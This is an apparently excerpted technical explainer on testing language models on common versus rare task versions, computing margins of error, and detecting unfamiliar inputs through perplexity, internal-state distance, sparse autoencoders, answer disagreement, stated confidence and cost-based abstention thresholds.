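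The test is uninformative if the model gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong, in both versions. If it gets nearly everything right, the tester can make both versions harder by the same amount. For example, each invoice could give a delivery date and payment terms of 45 days, and the model would have to find the quarter when payment is due.

### Likely answers and common tasks

The best-known tests of this kind used models that are now old. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words or numbers. Their paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, is the journal version of the study that the earlier cipher examples came from.

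Some of the experiments kept the task the same and changed how likely the correct answer was. For a cipher-decoding task, the researchers started with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with improbable ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" A program that decodes ciphers would handle all three equally well, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones.

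The other results for GPT-4 in this table follow the same pattern.

| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy on the likely or common version | Accuracy on the unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
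| Encode text in a 13-place shift cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate English into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its versions differ only for words that start with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions in the Pile of the version that turns "and" into "andway", 46 of the "anday" version, 26 of "andyay" and 8 of "andhay". They added a fifth version, "andsay", which had none. Models' accuracy at translating English into these versions broadly followed the counts, although the versions differ by at most a letter or two in a minority of words.

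Altogether, the researchers compared seven pairs of common and rare tasks. One pair asked for a word made from the first letters of a list, or from the second letters. Both of these lists spell RESPOND:

- revolve, edifice, scrappy, panicky, outlast, negated, drizzle (first letters)
- prequel, leaping, ascetic, splurge, policed, invader, edifice (second letters)

Because the answer is the same, its likelihood can't explain why all five models did much better with first letters.

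The researchers also tested all 25 possible shift ciphers. The most common shifts in web text are 1 (the simplest example), 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three and below 3% on each of the other 22. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method, but it still did especially well on 13.

The errors suggest that the models relied partly on which text was most likely. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities in a cipher with a shift of 10, GPT-4 seems to have recovered almost nothing from the input and responded with a famous quotation, "To be or not to be". With a shift of 13, it recovered nearly all of "their names were chanted for security reasons" but replaced the one surprising word, "chanted", with "changed". The second kind of error is harder for a user to notice.

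The main task in which a rare input made a large difference was recalling public figures' birthdays, which no procedure can produce.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

Writing a long chain of thought might help a model carry out a procedure it has rarely seen. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

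Likely answers still helped o1-preview, which scored 92% on the shift cipher when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. The same trend appeared in the other three tasks used to test this effect.

At first, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, with the model scoring about the same on both versions of five tasks, including acronyms, sorting and ciphers. But its scores were so high that they left little room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, a gap between shifts of 13 and 12 appeared when the researchers used less likely text as the answers.

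The chain of thought was sometimes longer for the rare version of a task even when accuracy was nearly the same. OpenAI didn't show users the reasoning, but it reported the number of tokens. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens with second letters. It also used more tokens on the rarer of the two ciphers. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about as many tokens for the rare version as for the common one.

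Token counts are therefore a useful second measure when accuracy is near 100%, although equal counts don't prove that both versions are equally familiar. They also suggest that if a company limits how long a model may reason in order to save money, accuracy may fall first on the rare cases.

This model is also old, so its exact scores are weak evidence about current models. Its results are mainly useful as a warning about method, because an easy test would have suggested that the difference in performance between common and rare tasks had disappeared.

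### Calculating the margin of error

Suppose a model gets a share *p₁* of *n₁* common items right and a share *p₂* of *n₂* rare items. The gap is *p₁* − *p₂*, and its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*).

If o1-preview's scores of 92% and 47% each came from 100 items, the part under the square root is 0.00074 + 0.00249 = 0.00323. Its square root is 0.057, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.11, or 11 points. The measured gap is 45 points, so the true gap probably lies between about 34 and 56.

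GPT-4's gap on the cipher was 38 points, 7 more than the weaker model's. With 100 items of each kind, that difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so we can't tell from these figures whether the stronger model was more or less sensitive to unlikely answers.

Smaller gaps take more test items to detect. If a model scores 90% on the common version and 85% on the rare one, the margin of error on that 5-point gap is about 9 points with 100 items of each. The tester would need about 330 items of each to reduce the margin to 5 points.

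Using the same items in both versions usually narrows the margin of error for the gap in accuracy. For each item *i*, let *dᵢ* be the share of tries the model got right on the common version minus the share it got right on the rare version. The gap is the average of the *dᵢ*, and its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the *dᵢ* and *n* is the number of items.

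Suppose a tester gives a model 100 invoices, each once in the common version and once in the rare version. The model gets 65 right in both, 20 right only in the common version, 5 right only in the rare version and 10 wrong in both. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of about 9 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and used the first formula, the margin would be about 11.

This method also prevents the common mistake of treating repeated tries as independent evidence. If a model answers 50 questions four times each, the 200 answers aren't independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Averaging the tries for each question first gives each question a single score.

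Both formulas fail when a score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets 100 out of 100 right, the first formula gives an uncertainty of zero for its accuracy. But a model that is wrong 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

When a task has no rare version, a tester can make one by changing a rule that people normally take for granted. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call these counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function *f*_w(*x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of background conditions. A counterfactual test changes *w* rather than just giving the model a new *x*, as an ordinary test does.

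Arithmetic in base 9 is an example. In ordinary base 10, 14 + 25 = 39. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so 4 + 5 makes one nine and no units. You write 0, carry 1 and get 40. The procedure is the same except for the number at which you carry.

The other tasks included these changes:

- **Programming.** An invented language called ThonPy is identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 and not from 0.
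- **Chess.** The knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model must judge whether an opening is legal.
- **Music.** One or two strings of a guitar or ukulele have a different tuning, and the model must say where to place the fingers for a chord.
- **Directions.** The compass points on a map are swapped or rotated, and the model must give the coordinates of objects.

A model might fail these tasks because it overlooked the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also gave each model a much easier question that depended on the rule. For base 9, they asked for the whole number that follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, so a model that answers 19 is still using base 10. If a model passes this check but gets the additions wrong, it probably understood the rule but failed to apply it. An accountant could run a similar check by asking the model which month the company's second quarter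 starts in.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks, so they hadn't simply memorized answers. But they did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions.

These results may occur because a model has had too little practice with the new rule, or because its practice with the old rule interferes. Base 9 involves both problems. One way to separate them is to test several unusual versions that conflict equally with the usual rule but differ in how common they are. Wu and colleagues chose bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, along with the less common 9 and 11. The versions of Pig Latin allow a similar comparison, and the results suggest that lack of practice matters in itself.

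### Are the rare versions simply harder?

One objection to some of the pairs above is that the rare version would be harder for anyone. Most people would probably be slower at reverse alphabetical order than alphabetical order, and at picking out second letters than first letters.

Even the two ciphers differ in more than how common they are. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same result. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode a 13-place cipher correctly, but not a 12-place one. Results from all 25 shifts largely resolve this objection. GPT-4 scored at least 50% with a shift of 3 and under 3% with a shift of 2, and it is hard to see why moving letters two places should be harder than moving them three.

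Another good control is Boar Etruscan, a code the researchers invented. It follows the rules of Pig Latin but adds "uv" where Pig Latin adds "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmuv". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all much better at translating English into Pig Latin than into Boar Etruscan. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 showed no clear difference, probably because they got almost everything wrong in both.

Unfamiliar tasks also affect people. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people did better on a task they had practiced than on a similar new one, and processed likely sentences more easily. They suspect that people are less sensitive than language models to how familiar a task is or how likely a sentence is, because people can apply an abstract procedure step by step. But they didn't test people under the same conditions, so their results can't establish how much models and people differ.

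That comparison may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use a model. An accountant who works more slowly on an unusual financial year can still assign every invoice correctly, whereas GPT-4 was nearly always wrong on rare ciphers. On acronyms, o1-preview behaved more like the accountant, using more tokens but remaining accurate.

A tester can choose a rare version that is clearly *easier* than the common one. If the model fails only on the easier version, difficulty can't be the cause. In the 15 puzzle described earlier, for example, the model solved scrambled boards but failed on one that was a single move from finished. Famous riddles provide many more examples.

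### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

In one well-known riddle, 100 closed lockers stand in a row. The first person changes the state of every locker, the second changes every second locker, the third every third, and so on up to the hundredth. Ten lockers end up open, because only lockers with square numbers change an odd number of times.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used puzzles like this to make "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles that people edited slightly to make the solution trivial. In an example from the instructions for those people, Google's Gemini answered 10 to both the original locker puzzle and its trivial version.

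These examples are good evidence that the failure exists, but not of how often it happens. People were instructed to check that large models still gave the original solution to the edited puzzle, so puzzles that models handled well would have tended to be excluded, much as Hakim's selection of problems favored small models. A tester who wants a failure rate should write the items before testing any models and keep all of them.

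*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) used a larger set of 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. Each variant requires the same kind of reasoning as the original but has a different correct answer. The models often answered a variant with the solution to the original puzzle, and the paper concludes that they usually failed to change their reasoning.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on classic probability paradoxes and on disguised versions, which had the same mathematics and answers but different stories that made them harder to recognize. The models were almost perfect on the originals, with the partial exception of Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by over 20% on average when the problems were disguised.

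The two designs test for different problems. One keeps a familiar story but changes the answer, and a model fails it by recognizing the puzzle and ignoring the change. The other changes the story but keeps the answer, and a model fails it because it doesn't recognize the puzzle and can't reliably work out the solution from scratch. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so it makes sense to use both.

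The objection about difficulty applies more strongly to the disguised paradoxes, because a new story may be longer or less clear than one that writers have polished for decades. A tester could check whether the new version is harder by giving both versions to people who know neither.

The same study included a version of the Monty Hall problem with the opposite answer. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. Changing the host's behavior can reverse this. For example, if the host offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the prize, switching always loses. Several models still recommended switching on the study's version.

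These studies are from October 2025 or earlier and from June 2026, so the newest models may do better. Famous puzzles are a special case because their original text occurs so often in training data. The accountants' invoices have no well-known original that a model could recite, so any tendency to assume the calendar year would probably be weaker.

### When every answer has to be right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), the most recent large test of simple tasks, measures whether small changes affect a model's answers, though it doesn't compare common and rare versions of the same task. It tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

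The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

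The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, and each solved every family at least once. But when every try had to succeed, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

Some drop is inevitable when a test requires more correct answers. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, and its errors are independent. It would give all 16 correct answers required for a family with probability 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, which is well below 85.8%. The probability of 0.97⁴, or 89%, is closer to 85.8% but covers only a single try at each of the family's four questions.

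The leading models therefore failed far fewer families than they would have if their errors were independent, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain families. If 3% of all answers were wrong, all of them in the 14.2% of families that the models failed, then about 21% (0.03/0.142) of the answers in those families were wrong, an average of more than three out of 16. With independent errors, the models would have failed 39% of families, most of them with just one wrong answer.

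Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with such scores could fail most multi-step tasks, as small errors add up. If errors were independent and the model got 97% of steps right, it would fail a 23-step task about half the time. But because errors cluster, the model could be reliable on a long task made up of steps it handles well, and could often fail a short task that includes a single step it handles badly.

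### How much of this is unfamiliarity?

Chance alone can't explain the failures, since the errors weren't spread evenly across families. But chance does play a part within the difficult families, where the same model was right on some tries and wrong on others.

Poor vision seems to cause the most wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of them to visual perception. According to Rojas, 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so questions with images were probably about twice as likely to get wrong answers as questions without them. Longer reasoning also helped far less with images than with text, possibly because a model that has misread the picture continues reasoning from the same mistake.

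Unfamiliar text may have caused some of the other 27% of wrong answers, but the exam can't show how many, because its questions are all new and none has a common counterpart of equal difficulty. Some categories also test other weaknesses. One category of 52 questions requires the model to suppress its natural output to follow an instruction, so failures there may come from strong priors.

Unfamiliarity can also cause visual errors. Photo captions probably mention steaming coffee far more often than they count the mugs without steam. A model with little training in spotting what is missing may do it badly, and a researcher might reasonably classify its mistakes as visual errors.

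The scores probably also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. By that measure, the best models made fewer errors than individual raters did, although the raters may have made careless mistakes that they would have corrected on a second look.

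Despite these limits, scoring a matched pair the way the exam was scored could reveal smaller differences. The accountants could write four variations of each invoice question for both the calendar year and the company's year, ask each variation four times, and compare how often all 16 answers are right. If the model were right 99% of the time on the common version and 97% on the rare one, the gap on single tries would be 2 points. If errors were independent, the model would get all 16 answers right for 85% of the common questions and 61% of the rare ones, a gap of 24 points. That gap would be smaller if errors clustered, as they did in the exam.

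The accountants should treat each family as one item when they calculate the margin of error, because the 16 answers in a family are related. Kelly and colleagues do this for their exam by resampling. A program draws 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the scores gives the margin of error. The accountants should also keep their questions private, as Google DeepMind did with 432 of the exam's 544 questions, because a rare question can become familiar once it is on the web.

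## Warning signs from the model, and when not to use its answer

A matched pair can show in advance that a model does badly on a rare kind of task. A working system also has to judge each input as it arrives, usually without a right answer to check against. Some signals measure how unusual the input is for the model, while others measure the model's confidence in its answer. The two can disagree, because a model can be very confident in its answer to an unusual question.

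| Signal | What it measures | Access it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the input | How poorly the model predicts the wording | Probabilities of the input tokens | Unusual tasks in ordinary words |
| Probability of the answer | How strongly the model favors what it wrote | Probabilities of the output tokens | Confident errors |
| Distance from typical internal states | How far the model's internal numbers are from their usual values | The model's internals and a sample of normal inputs | Unusual inputs that form a tight cluster |
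| Disagreement between answers | Whether repeated tries give the same answer | Several answers to each question | Errors that the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | The probability the model gives when asked | Ordinary access | Overconfidence |

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sell access to leading models often don't reveal token probabilities or internal states. Their customers can usually rely only on the last two signals, and perhaps on an unusually long chain of thought.

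### Perplexity

For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(*uᵢ* | *u*₁ … *uᵢ*₋₁)),

where *P*(*uᵢ* | *u*₁ … *uᵢ*₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token *i* after seeing the tokens before it. You get the same result by multiplying the probabilities together, taking the *N*th root and dividing 1 by it.

Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives the words of "Please close the door" probabilities of 1/64, 1/16, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/4,096, and its fourth root is 1/8. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. If the sentence ended in "ferret" instead of "door", and "ferret" had a probability of 1/8,192, the perplexity would be 64.

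A text with low perplexity can still be out-of-distribution, because an unusual task can be plainly worded, like the accountants' questions about quarters. A page that repeats one line 200 times is also easy to predict after the first few lines, although training data contain few such pages. A model may also handle high-perplexity text well. For example, it may have no trouble copying a serial number, even though the number is almost impossible to predict.

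In a long text, the average can also hide a strange detail. In a 2,000-token contract, changing one token's probability from 1/2 to 1/8,192 raises the perplexity by only 0.4%. Calculating perplexity separately for each sentence makes such details easier to find.

### The probability of the answer

When a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as "scam" and "not a scam", the simplest signal is the highest probability it gives to any label. *At the Edge of Understanding* credits this method to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who noted that out-of-distribution inputs tended to get lower maximum probabilities. For longer answers, researchers often calculate the perplexity of the text the model wrote.

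*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on another team's news summarization model, which was fine-tuned on BBC articles. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The perplexity of the summaries scored 82.6% at distinguishing Reddit posts from BBC articles, but only 41.7% for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model therefore usually assigned higher probability to the wording of its summaries of these unfamiliar articles than to that of its BBC summaries.

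Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier observation that may help explain this. A summarizer trained on BBC articles often wrote "All images are copyrighted" when it was given CNN articles. A stock sentence like that is easy to predict, so a model can give it a high probability even though it is useless as a summary.

Another reason, according to Hofmann and colleagues, is that an article has many valid summaries, so even a good one may be improbable. Translation allows less variation, and there perplexity averaged 72.3%, about the same as the 71.5% for a standard measure of distance between internal states.

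If a model makes a mistake early in its chain of thought, it may assign a high probability to a wrong answer because that answer follows from the text it has already written. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is correct.

### Distance from typical internal states

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which together make up its internal state. A developer can record these states for a sample of normal inputs and measure how far a new input lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *d*:

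*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

Here *z* is the new input's internal state, usually averaged over its tokens, *μ* is the average state for normal inputs, and Σ describes how those states vary. If the state were a single number, *d* would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. For example, if normal emails average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an email at 16 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation were 6, its distance would be 1.

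Averaging over tokens can hide what makes a text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which normal texts have two tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unusual texts have two tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average about (0, 0). Their method learns which tokens to emphasize, and raised the AUROC for CNN and Daily Mail articles from 69.0% to 97.5%.

Simpler measures can also work. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found that cosine distance, which compares the directions of two internal states, did best among common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

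But a detector can score well because of a superficial difference between inputs, such as length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a detector that scored 0.919 at distinguishing spam from normal text messages. Among messages of similar length, its score fell to 0.530, close to chance.

Distance can also rank inputs backwards. On hateful tweets, one distance measure scored 0.444, although a classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 using the same internal features. The hateful tweets were farther from the normal average as a group, but they varied less. The average squared distance is the sum of two parts:

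(distance between the group's center and the normal average)² + spread within the group.

In an invented example, normal inputs have a squared center distance of 0 and a spread of 9, totaling 9. Unusual inputs have a squared center distance of 4 and a spread of 1, totaling 5, so the detector would tend to give them lower scores than normal inputs.

Saghir used small models and counted inputs as out-of-distribution if they differed from a chosen reference group, even when pretraining had covered them. Distance worked well on some other tasks. These results are a good reason to test a detector on known examples of similar length before relying on it.

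### What a sparse autoencoder can detect

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that represents a model's internal state as a mixture of patterns from a large learned set. The state produced by a familiar input can usually be matched with a few patterns, while an unusual input may need many or may never be matched well.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues used this idea to detect unfamiliar inputs. For an internal state *x*, the autoencoder calculates the strength *zᵢ* of each pattern and then rebuilds the state as *Dz*, where *D* contains the patterns. Training minimizes

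‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*,

so the autoencoder learns to rebuild states accurately while keeping the total strength of the patterns low. A larger λ leads it to use fewer of them.

The researchers combined poor rebuilding and unusual patterns into an "energy score":

*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² / *s* + Σ *zᵢ* log((1 − *pᵢ*) / *pᵢ*).

Here *s* is the median rebuilding error on the autoencoder's training data, and *pᵢ* is how often pattern *i* was active in that data. With natural logarithms, a pattern active half the time has a weight of 0, and one active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6. The score is high when the autoencoder rebuilds a state badly or uses rare patterns to describe it.

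The researchers tested the score on the small model mentioned earlier, a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained only on typo-free stories. The model read one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text divided into tokens. The researchers swapped neighboring letters, replaced letters with nearby ones on the keyboard, or changed capitalization.

When every word had a typo, the model's internal states activated nearly 30% more patterns than for clean text. The average energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. Shakespeare averaged 600.4, so style also affected the score.

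The next table shows the AUROC for distinguishing clean stories from stories with typos.

| Signal | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (how uncertain the model's predictions are) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At the heavier typo rate, a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean text correctly classified 97.7% of clean samples and 99.8% of those with typos. But the best threshold depends on the kind and severity of the change, which users often don't know in advance. The method also requires access to the model's internal states and a suitable autoencoder, so it is mainly practical for developers and users of open models.

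### Are typos really unfamiliar to models trained on the web?

The researchers also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They left numerals and the general instructions unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

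These drops are large for such a small change, but they probably show what happens in the tail of the training distribution, not outside it. The web is full of typos, and the researchers say that Llama probably saw many in training, though exam questions with typos are likely rarer.

Some of the drop may have occurred because typos kept Llama from recognizing questions it had memorized. On a version of the exam designed to avoid questions from training data, typos in 75% of words lowered its accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. Typos in 5% of words caused more than twice that drop on the ordinary exam. An unnoticed difference between the clean and altered runs could also explain the sudden drop on the ordinary exam.

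Typos can also make a question harder for anyone. Swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual", and making the second letter of "CO" lowercase turns carbon monoxide into cobalt.

Llama's internal states activated more patterns as typos increased, which the researchers interpret as the model inferring irrelevant concepts. But Llama processes text as word fragments, and a misspelled word often splits into more of them, so some of the increase may simply come from the longer input. The toy model avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the energy score detects unfamiliar text. The exam results are more useful as a practical warning that small spelling errors can matter. All three models are small or old by current standards, so the exact drops may not apply to the strongest models.

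### Disagreement between repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, at least some of those answers must be wrong. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement while ignoring differences in wording. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a program collects several answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

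*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*.

In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. D's share of the answers is 0.4 and the other three options have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. If all five answers had been D, the entropy would have been zero.

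The paper also reports that the model gave "D" a probability near 1 when it wrote a single answer. That seems inconsistent, because the model should then almost always repeat D. The two measurements probably used different settings. The example is therefore more useful for showing how to calculate semantic entropy than for showing that it beats token probabilities.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence for comparing repeated answers. It tested models on finding names in financial text. As the text became less like the training data, the probability of the whole answer became a worse guide to errors, and its score fell from 0.764 to 0.637. Agreement between repeated answers held up best, but it scored only 0.663 on tweets. These figures come from a single training run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

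Semantic entropy can't catch an error that a model makes every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on common misconceptions and got an AUROC of only 0.58 for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes that the original paper on semantic entropy explicitly treated confident errors as a separate problem.

This limitation is serious for unfamiliar inputs, because a strong prior, such as assuming the calendar year, can produce the same wrong answer every time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a small classifier trained to predict correctness helped. But the classifier needs labeled examples, and the study covered only short questions and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

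### The model's stated confidence

Anyone can ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81, while a right one adds only 0.01.

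Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Guessing randomly among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score about 0.188, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, partly because it was severely overconfident about spatial questions and words in books. The best models were slightly too cautious on the unknowable questions, so they have some ability to recognize what they don't know.

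The same two leading models did far worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 46 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Scale AI figures from February 2026 reproduced in an encyclopedia article on the test. But Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the organizers accepted questions only if several leading models had failed on them. This selection makes models look overconfident. If a model is right on 90 of the 100 questions where it states 90% confidence, then on a test made from the other ten it would state 90% confidence and get every answer wrong.

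Thinking longer doesn't reliably bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after solving problems. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 34 points before solving to 47 afterwards. GPT-5.4's gap was 48 points before solving.

One likely cause of overconfidence is that most tests score answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues. Reasoning models also tend to state the same few confidence values, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). If a model reports 95% confidence for nearly every answer, the number can't help a user choose which answers to check.

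*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, covers the newest models and penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

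Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so some current models decline very consistently when they lack a fact. But a low rate is little evidence of how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test also concerns missing facts, so a low rate doesn't show that a model will notice when it has misapplied an unusual rule.

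### Why most alarms can be false

Detectors can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested small classifiers that read Gemini's internal states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One classifier trained on short inputs missed 10% of these requests when the input was short but 88% when it was long.

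Even a detector that works well can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right. In general, if *r* is the share of unfamiliar inputs, *t* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

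*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

These numbers are realistic for a good detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method from Hofmann and colleagues caught 87% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, while ordinary Mahalanobis distance caught 8%. If these articles made up 1% of the inputs, about 15% of the alarms from Hofmann and colleagues' method would be correct, compared with under 2% of those from Mahalanobis distance.

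A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the example, a person could find 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs by checking the 585 flagged ones instead of all 10,000. But a system that refused every flagged input would turn away 495 familiar requests. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this problem by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

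### Choosing when to abstain

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the question to a person. A system that abstains more often answers fewer questions, but it usually gets a smaller share of them wrong. Researchers call the share of questions answered *coverage* and the error rate among those answers *selective risk*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with the first formal account of this trade-off.

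The best threshold depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong. If a right answer costs nothing, the system should answer only when

*p* × (cost of an error) < cost of a referral.

If an error carries a loss of 10 and referring the question to a person carries a loss of 1, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. If that person also makes errors 2% of the time, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2, and the threshold rises to 12%.

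In a hypothetical example, 100 questions fall into four groups of 25, with error rates of 2%, 8%, 20% and 50%. The system answers the questions in the groups with the lowest error rates and refers the rest.

| Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Total cost of errors and referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 |
| 25 | 2% | 80 |
| 50 | 5% | 75 |
| 75 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 20% | 200 |

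Answering 50 questions gives the lowest expected loss. If the model answers 75, the average error rate is only 10%, but the third group's error rate is 20%, so each answer in that group has an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from a referral. The threshold therefore has to apply to each question, or to each group of similar questions, and not to the average.

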